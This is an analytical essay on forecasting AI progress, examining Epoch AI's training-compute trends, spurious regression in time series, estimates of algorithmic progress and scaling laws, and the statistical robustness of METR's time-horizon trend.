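The acceleration around 2010 appears robust. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.6 months when they dated the start of the deep learning era to 2010, and 5.7 months when they dated it to 2012. Vision and language models, fitted separately, had similar doubling times of 6.0 and 4.8 months, so a changing mix of fields is unlikely to have created the overall trend.

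The separate large-scale era is more doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average of models from around the same time because it reproduced their selection. But a threshold can divide any set of points into an upper and a lower band, even if the two groups don't differ in kind. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 changed the upper band's doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the slope does not depend much on the exact cut-off, but this doesn't show that there were two trends. Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction and that the data could also be read as a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017.

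In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI looked for breaks more formally, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For notable models as a whole, no trend with a break scored reliably better than a simple exponential. For frontier models, a trend with a slowdown around 2018 scored best in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the method searched for the best-fitting date, a practice Zivot and Andrews criticised, and because the AI models in a running top ten are not independent. Epoch AI also warned that the date and the growth rates were sensitive to how it treated outliers.

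The apparent slowdown in compute growth around 2018 had a plausible explanation. Before then, experiments were small relative to the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Runs beyond about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

### What happened after each estimate

In 2018, OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. It warned against being confident that the trend would end soon, but the trend broke almost immediately. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Had the trend continued, GPT-3 would have used roughly 500 times as much.

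OpenAI had calculated correctly. Sevilla and colleagues fitted their own, larger dataset over nearly the same years and got a doubling time of 3.7 months with all models and 4.5 months without the large-scale ones. The problem was that the data ended with a few exceptionally large projects, so a forecast starting from them projected their unusual size into later years.

The slower trend for large-scale models then proved too slow. It stood at about 8 × 10²³ operations in early 2022, and a doubling every 9.9 months would have brought it to 2 × 10²⁴ by March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 2 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the largest model of its time will usually lie above the average line for large models.)

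Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of growth of 4 to 5 times a year has done better. Starting from GPT-3, it gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, but this is a weak test because GPT-4 was already in the data. With only data from before GPT-3, the estimated growth rate would have ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on whether the analyst used notable or frontier models. Predictions for December 2023 based on those two rates differ by a factor of about 15.

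The next record was a fairer test of the trend. Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year, the largest run would reach about 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, which is within that range.

By then, however, the largest models were often not the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If compute had grown 5 times a year, it would have increased about 56-fold over that period. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models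 gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to keep up that pattern.

Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, which follows a model's initial training to predict text (pretraining). Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for "reasoning" models then let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute by doing more post-training, according to Epoch AI's rough estimate. OpenAI was short of time and could not yet apply these techniques at GPT-4.5's scale, so it used them on a smaller model.

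Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on the Chinese games site 3DM, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company used more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips to train GPT-6. This number is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it. 100,000 of these chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at one-third utilisation, would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in one month or 1.3 × 10²⁷ in six.

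In December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier of capability. Nesov pointed out that the very largest Claude models could have used more. The trend in the largest runs could therefore still hold, but it no longer describes a typical leading model.

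### Spending and chips

The best reason to believe that growth in compute is real is that analysts can measure its causes separately. Epoch AI divided the growth of frontier training runs since 2018 into three parts: each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, training time by a factor of 1.53 and the speed of each chip by a factor of 1.41. These multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the direct estimate of 4.2, because different figures are available for different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

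Training costs provide another check on the growth of compute. *Trends in AI* reports that these costs are rising 3.5 times a year and that the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute is growing 5.2 times a year, very close to the direct estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts often estimate costs from the same information about chips and training time. Costs have also not always risen so fast. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016.

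Company spending provides more independent evidence of the growth in compute, and capability indexes have no comparable outside check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Mistakes in counting operations can't explain that increase, although the money also pays for running models and for experiments.

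The definition of a training run could still introduce artifacts. Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now rely heavily on post-training, synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, an analyst can reasonably count the large model's compute or leave it out. The usual count also excludes experiments. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship model's final training run shrank.

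The physical causes that make the trend credible also limit it. Epoch AI argues that training runs of more than about nine months are not economical, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027. It estimates that training time has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020. If training time stopped growing, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster.

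Chip production is growing more slowly than that. *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. The leading companies can outpace production for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total production once they hold most of the supply.

Epoch AI expects the current trends to last through 2030. They could not last much longer at today's rate of cost growth. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and if costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, a single training run would cost $1 trillion about six years later, in 2031. That is slightly more than the world's current annual capital spending on AI.

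## Does compute explain progress, or do both merely rise?

Forecasters extend the compute trend mainly because they believe that more compute produces more capable models. Compute and capability are strongly correlated. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. But two quantities that both rise for a decade will show a similar pattern even if neither affects the other.

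### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation was 0.95. If the 46 observations were independent, that would be more than six standard errors from zero, with odds of many millions to one against it arising by chance. Yule thought the correlation was meaningless. He was not satisfied with the usual explanation, that both quantities depended on time, because he did not regard time as a cause.

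The test failed because successive years are not independent observations. Yule illustrated this with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation is zero over a whole cycle, but over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line. The correlation over a short stretch is therefore usually close to +1 or −1, the values furthest from the true correlation of zero.

### One random walk against another

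Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often this happens with random walks. They generated two walks of 50 values each from separate random shocks, so that the walks were unrelated by construction. They then fitted the equation

y(t) = a + βx(t) + e(t)

and calculated the t-statistic of β, which analysts usually treat as significant if it is above about 2 in either direction. Granger and Newbold repeated the procedure 100 times. A valid test would have found a significant relation about five times, but theirs found one 77 times. In a second set of 100 simulations the figure was 76, so the often-quoted "three quarters" is right.

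This happens because x has nothing to do with y, so the error term e(t) contains all of y's wandering and is itself a random walk. The standard-error formula wrongly treats these errors as independent, and in the first set of simulations it gave standard errors about 5.6 times too small. Granger and Newbold concluded that the threshold for significance should have been 11.2 instead of 2.

Adding more variables made false positives more common. Regressing a random walk on five unrelated random walks gave a statistically significant result 96% of the time, with an average R² of 0.59.

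A longer record doesn't help either. Phillips proved in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1986) that the t-statistic grows without limit as the series gets longer. The estimate of β stays random because the two random walks keep wandering further, whereas with ordinary data it would settle at zero. Meanwhile, its calculated standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. A typical t-statistic of 4.5 at 50 observations would therefore be about 14 at 500.

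Drift adds a further problem for AI data. If x and y each rise by a fixed amount per period, the estimated slope from regressing y on x approaches y's increase divided by x's, and R² approaches 1, even if the series are unrelated. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and frontier compute has grown about fivefold a year. Regressing capability on the logarithm of compute would therefore give a gain of about 0.8 units for every tenfold increase in compute, with an excellent fit, regardless of how much compute contributed to the gain.

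### Ways to check

The simplest remedy is to regress changes on changes:

Δy(t) = c + βΔx(t) + e(t)

When Granger and Newbold used changes instead of levels in their random walks, false positives fell from 76% to 8%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure from 1947 to 1962, which had an R² of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes (R² can be negative when adjusted for the number of variables). They suggested fitting both versions and comparing them, rather than using changes alone. Changes contain little information about long-run relations, and if new compute takes a year or two to improve models, comparing same-year changes will miss the effect.

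A second approach is to test for cointegration. Two series that each have a unit root are cointegrated if there is some β for which

u(t) = y(t) − βx(t)

is stationary, meaning that u keeps returning to a constant level. Each series can wander anywhere, but they can't wander far apart. To test for this, an analyst estimates β by regression and then applies a Dickey–Fuller test to u. The critical values have to be stricter than usual, because least squares has already picked the β that keeps u small. Cointegration is evidence of a lasting relation, but it leaves the direction open. Compute might improve models, or better models might attract the money to buy compute. The test also suffers from the low power of all unit-root tests on short records.

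Analysts can also inspect the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line. The Durbin–Watson statistic is the sum of squared changes in the residuals divided by the sum of their squares. It is near 2 if the residuals are independent and near 0 if each is close to the one before. When Granger and Newbold regressed one random walk on another, the statistic averaged 0.32. They argued that a low value means the equation is wrong, however high its R².

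McCallum is less worried about spurious regression. In *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, he simulates several typical cases and finds that false positives fall close to their proper rate once the analyst corrects for persistent residuals. Nelson and Kang found such corrections less effective, removing only part of the bias when they regressed a random walk on time. In either case, the analyst must first notice that the residuals are persistent.

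The best way to tell whether compute explains progress or merely rises alongside it is to run an experiment. If researchers set the amount of compute themselves, other things that rose over the same years can't explain its effect on progress.

### Five decades of computing capital

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, try to explain AI research output since about 1970 by the growth of computing. Their model is a standard production function from economics:

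Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is the stock of computing power in the United States. They calculate it by dividing yearly investment in computers by the price of computing, adding up the results and subtracting depreciation. L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. Y is one of six measures of output: AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, a language benchmark, an image benchmark, and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

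Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the difference by the exponent of 0.2 on computing power, K. If K doubles every two years, K^0.2 doubles every ten. This works only if the workforce, L, barely grows, because labour's exponent is four times as large. If L grew by 3% a year, output would double about every seven and a half years.

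Their method has one real protection against spurious regression. They took the exponents from official statistics for 2017 instead of estimating them from the series they wanted to explain. In those statistics, about 80% of the value added by the research and development industry went to employees. They fitted only A, which moves each curve up or down. The resulting R² ranged from 0.66 for the image benchmark to 0.93 for patents.

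But those figures come from levels, where a high R² shows little more than that inputs and outputs grew at broadly similar rates. Douglas and Verstyuk showed that their model beats a doubling every two years, which is a weak baseline. They did not report a comparison with a steady exponential that leaves out compute, which might have done as well. They also did not regress changes on changes or test for unit roots or cointegration, although they acknowledged that a few decades of autocorrelated annual data make a small sample.

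The residuals they describe are not reassuring, because they show long runs on one side of the line, the pattern that a low Durbin–Watson statistic indicates. Papers and patents were mostly above the model's predictions in the early decades and below them in the last one, while the benchmarks showed the opposite pattern.

The benchmark index also doubled every two and a half to three years, far faster than the model implies. Douglas and Verstyuk think AI's share of all computing probably rose, and note that chip designer Nvidia's revenue went from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI compute doubled every six months, K^0.2 would double every two and a half years, which is about right for the index but too fast for papers. The explanation is plausible, but someone who can choose the input series after seeing the output can make the model fit most rates of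 growth.

Regressing changes on changes might not answer the question with these data. K grows almost entirely because the price of computing falls, and Douglas and Verstyuk interpolated that price between scattered published figures, so K's yearly changes contain little real information. Before 2000, their series have only one value per decade.

### Separating compute from algorithms

Better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Nobody can observe this "algorithmic progress" directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that compute doesn't explain. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much of the improvement they credit to compute.

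*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It fits an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the loss (the error in predicting text) falls with model size, amount of training data and publication date. The paper concludes that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, and the paper attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to that growth.

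A simplified version of their equation, with training data D as the only input, shows why the two effects are hard to separate:

ln L = c − β ln D − γt

Here L is the loss, t is the date and γ/β is the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that developers increased their data at a perfectly steady rate g, so that ln D = gt. The equation becomes

ln L = c − (βg + γ)t

The data now determine only the sum βg + γ, so a large effect of scale with little algorithmic progress fits exactly as well as a small effect with a lot of progress. Ho and colleagues could separate the two effects only because real models deviate from the trend. They listed this correlation among their limitations.

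*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that those deviations are not random, because developers decide how much to scale after seeing how good their algorithms are. A company with better algorithms may need less data to beat its rivals. Its models then perform well despite being trained on little data, so the regression underestimates the effect of data, β, and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, while Whitfill puts the value from controlled experiments at about 0.37. Because algorithmic progress is calculated as γ/β, it could be overstated about ninefold, and the halving time could be six years rather than eight months.

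Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. The bias could also go the other way if the companies with the most data have the best algorithms. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when better algorithms tended to come with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to come with more (+0.5).

### Gains that depend on scale

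Ho and colleagues' main equation also assumes that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They warned that this might be false, and that they had not directly observed a 22,000-fold gain in their data. They tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, but these fitted about equally well, so the historical data were not enough to choose between them.

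In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced modern components of a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with older ones to measure how much compute each had saved. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Even with estimates from other studies for better data and other improvements, the total reduction for small models was below a factor of 100.

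They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. They subtracted the irreducible loss, which no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable, and found that the remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. The ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute a transformer needs for the same loss therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

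| | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Statistical fit to published models | Experiments on small models, extrapolated |
| Total efficiency gain by 2023 | 22,000× | 3,360× |
| Gain per year | 2.8× | 2.1× |
| Share of the gain that depends on scale (in logarithms) | None, by assumption | 88% |

The 3,360 is the product of three factors: 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 for a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 for everything else. Only the first two depend on scale.

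The total is much less certain than the contrast between small and large models. The largest transformers in the experiments had about 29 million parameters and used around 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation to 1.3 × 10²² covers almost five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho and colleagues' figure. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

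If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network at a time. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. The exponential trend relative to LSTMs requires no new inventions and is an artifact of the baseline combined with growing compute.

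*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading of the same evidence, in which researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because compute was growing. If compute had stayed flat, they might have found more improvements for small models.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but they were reached in different ways. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers a gain of about 3 times a year from the falling prices of running models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower estimate of about 1.6 times a year, with data and model size held fixed. The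 highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which follows the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the progress may come from better data instead of better algorithms.

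### Experiments that set compute directly

The effect of compute on loss is much better established than any of these rates. In a scaling experiment, researchers train models with the same design, choose how much compute each one gets, and measure the loss on text the models have not seen. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips. For their modern transformer, each tenfold increase in compute cut the reducible loss by about 19%. AI research did not change much in those three days, so the passage of time cannot explain why the models with more compute did better, and the objection about spurious regression does not apply.

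The exact exponents are less secure. OpenAI's first scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, implied that developers should spend most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Later work traced this advice to errors in the exponents, caused partly by the small size of the test models and by leaving some of their parameters out of the count. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded from experiments with more than 400 smaller models that model size and data should grow equally, and then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, to test the prediction. Gundlach and colleagues reproduce their formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

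L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.13. Multiplying both numbers by ten, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers the predicted loss to 1.91.

But the formula does not quite match the advice to increase model size and data equally. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the best model size grows as C^0.45 and the best amount of data as C^0.55. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' data and found an exponent for data of about 0.37 and an irreducible loss of 1.8. If the data exponent is 0.37 and the other is unchanged, model size grows as C^0.52 and data as C^0.48, which is much closer to equal growth. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the best number of tokens per parameter would rise by a factor of 2.4 with the original exponents, but fall by about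 a third with the revised one. The correction also affects Whitfill's argument, because an experimental exponent of 0.28 would make the overstatement sevenfold instead of ninefold.

Such mistakes can occur even when error bars are narrow. Gundlach and colleagues reported 95% intervals of at most ±0.001 on each exponent in their fits, but expected larger uncertainties from the tuning of the models, the dataset and the assumed irreducible loss. Their exponent of 0.093 is close to the 0.092–0.106 of another recent study and well below the 0.154 of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and split it into tokens differently.

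### From loss to ability, and to dates

The evidence that compute improves useful ability is thinner than the evidence that it lowers loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closest to an experiment. It compares models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, where models in the same generation share a training recipe but differ in compute. A tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 0.28 to 0.46 capability units, depending on the generation. This is about half of the 0.8 that a regression on the two frontier trends would suggest. Compute therefore does seem to improve ability, but the simple correlation overstates the effect. The comparison rests on only twelve models, all from one developer. It is also the basis for an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50.

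After GPT-4, leading models kept improving with much less growth in training compute than before, which makes the two effects easier to tell apart. At the average LLaMA slope, even tripling GPT-4's compute would add only about 0.18 units, but GPT-5 scored 1.05 units above GPT-4. Most of that gain must have come from something other than a bigger final training run, such as better data or the training methods behind reasoning models.

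Scaling experiments also contain no dates. They can show what a hundred times more compute would do to the loss, but not when anyone will buy it, and developers' budgets depend partly on how impressive the previous models were. To forecast a date, one also has to know how far algorithmic progress would continue if compute stopped growing. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the recent pace. If 88% of the efficiency gains needed growing compute, as in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the figure would be nearer 0.04. (This is a crude comparison, because their 88% covers only pretraining up to 2023.)

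GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 is evidence against the lower figure, at least for compute in the final training run. It is weaker evidence about total compute, because companies have also been spending more on experiments, which may have produced the better methods. A direct test would have to vary a whole company's research compute while holding its staff and ideas fixed, which is hardly practical.

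## The straight line in METR's time horizons

Unlike scaling experiments, METR's chart of time horizons plots ability against models' release dates. The points lie unusually close to a straight line, but some of that regularity could come from the method, which fits curves to the data twice.

### From test runs to a line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They timed specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on a collection of tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, t. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the runs. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

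p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where p is the probability of success, σ is the logistic function and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If β is 0.86, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. That gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

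The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The second step is to fit a straight line through the models' horizons:

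log₂ h = a + b × release date

The March 2025 line had a doubling time (1/b) of about seven months and accounted for 98% of the variation. A later version of the paper puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Over the period that version covers, horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, or nearly 12 doublings.

A random walk with drift could fit a line just as closely, and the interval doesn't account for that possibility. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it measures how much the slope depends on the choice of tasks, but not how much it depends on which models companies happened to build and when.

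METR kept adding models until May 2026, when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, so horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

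### Whether the method makes the line

A common objection is that the line follows almost by construction. If β is the same for every model, a model's overall success rate determines its horizon, regardless of which tasks it passed. METR mostly tests models that seem likely to advance the frontier, and developers train their models on similar kinds of work. Each new model will therefore probably pass a few more tasks than the last, and its horizon will land near the line.

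The objection is right that the horizon contains little more than a test score. Suppose task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. Suppose also that a model passes every task shorter than its horizon and fails every longer one. A score of 50% then gives a horizon of 5.5 minutes, 75% gives 99 minutes and 90% gives 9.4 hours. Each doubling of the horizon adds 6 percentage points to the score, so exponential growth at METR's original rate means the score rises by about 10 points a year.

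The logarithmic spacing of the tasks therefore turns a steady rise in the score into exponential growth, but it can't make the score rise steadily. If scores had stalled for two years and then jumped, the chart would have shown a plateau and then a jump. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. Passing one more task usually raises a model's horizon, but whether the new point falls on the line depends on when the model comes out.

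The choice of a logistic curve matters even less to the trend. Analysts who replace it with a straight line, or with local averages that assume no particular shape, still get an exponential trend. The logistic curve is symmetrical around 50%, so it puts the horizon near the middle of the range of task lengths over which a model goes from nearly always passing to nearly always failing, and other methods put it in roughly the same place.

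A better objection is that METR's original collection had only 14 tasks that took a person between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours but never on tasks of two to four hours, and METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. With so few tasks, one or two more successes could change a model's estimated horizon a lot.

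### How far the analysis moves the horizons

METR studied this sensitivity itself in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), which begins with a mistake that METR had just corrected. METR's software had subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when fitting each curve, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the error inflated the most recent horizons. The correction reduced them by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

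Barry then looked at failures on easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks much shorter than a model's horizon, so even a few careless failures there make it shallower. Barry replaced every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This made the results strictly better, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR (2026) had described a similar oddity in January. A model that improves on tasks it rarely completes can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because two parameters have to describe the whole curve.

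Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow more careless errors and methods that assume no fixed shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The fit that best predicted results on held-out tasks used a single slope for all models, which suggests that METR's separate slopes for each model mostly fit noise.

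The solutions to about 15% of the tasks are public, so models might have seen them in training. Leaving those tasks out changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research engineering tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%.

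Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks of this type. Barry thinks the drop probably shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Leaked solutions can't explain the general trend, since most models' horizons are nearly the same when measured on the private tasks alone.

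The table shows how the choices affect Opus 4.6's estimated horizon, which was the longest at the time and therefore the most sensitive to them. Two rows include a correction for noise, described below.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| All tasks, corrected for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
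| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Every row lies within METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, although the last is at its edge. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports this interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and says it is wide because the best models had nearly saturated the test.

As with estimates of training compute, errors of this size matter mainly over short records. Lowering an estimate from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes about 1.2 doublings. The horizon had doubled about 14 times since GPT-2, so that correction to the latest model's estimate would lengthen the average doubling time by less than a tenth. But if the horizon had doubled three times in the past year, the same correction would lengthen that year's doubling time from 4 months to about 6½. Such an error could therefore make progress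 appear to have accelerated recently.

### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curves as if the length of each task were known exactly. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR had no usable human time, it relied on an expert's estimate, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Estimates are most common among the long tasks now used to test the best models. In its January revision, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

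Random errors of this kind don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest recorded times. A disproportionate share of those times are too high, just as the highest exam scores include more than their share of lucky guesses. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

To estimate by how much, Barry added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons responded and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. The correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by more than a third but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. It is very uncertain, because when Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. A cruder check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

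Errors that affect all tasks equally don't change the slope of the trend. If the human completion times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double, and every point on the logarithmic chart would move up by the same distance. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the models' estimates together.

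In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the trend by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores when it averages the successful ones, raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

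A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by about eight months at the original doubling rate, or a little over four months at the present one.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could bias the slope. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks would have been. The range from one minute to eight hours would then span 9.9 doublings instead of the apparent 8.9, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

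An error that affects some tasks more than others can have a larger effect. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the human times for SWE-bench may explain the difference. These times were estimates for an engineer familiar with the code, and they may understate how long an outsider would need, especially on easier tasks. That would exaggerate the range of task lengths and make progress look faster.

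### What a doubling means

Even if the slope is right, a doubling of the horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian examined this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve, f, which can take any shape that never falls:

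ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

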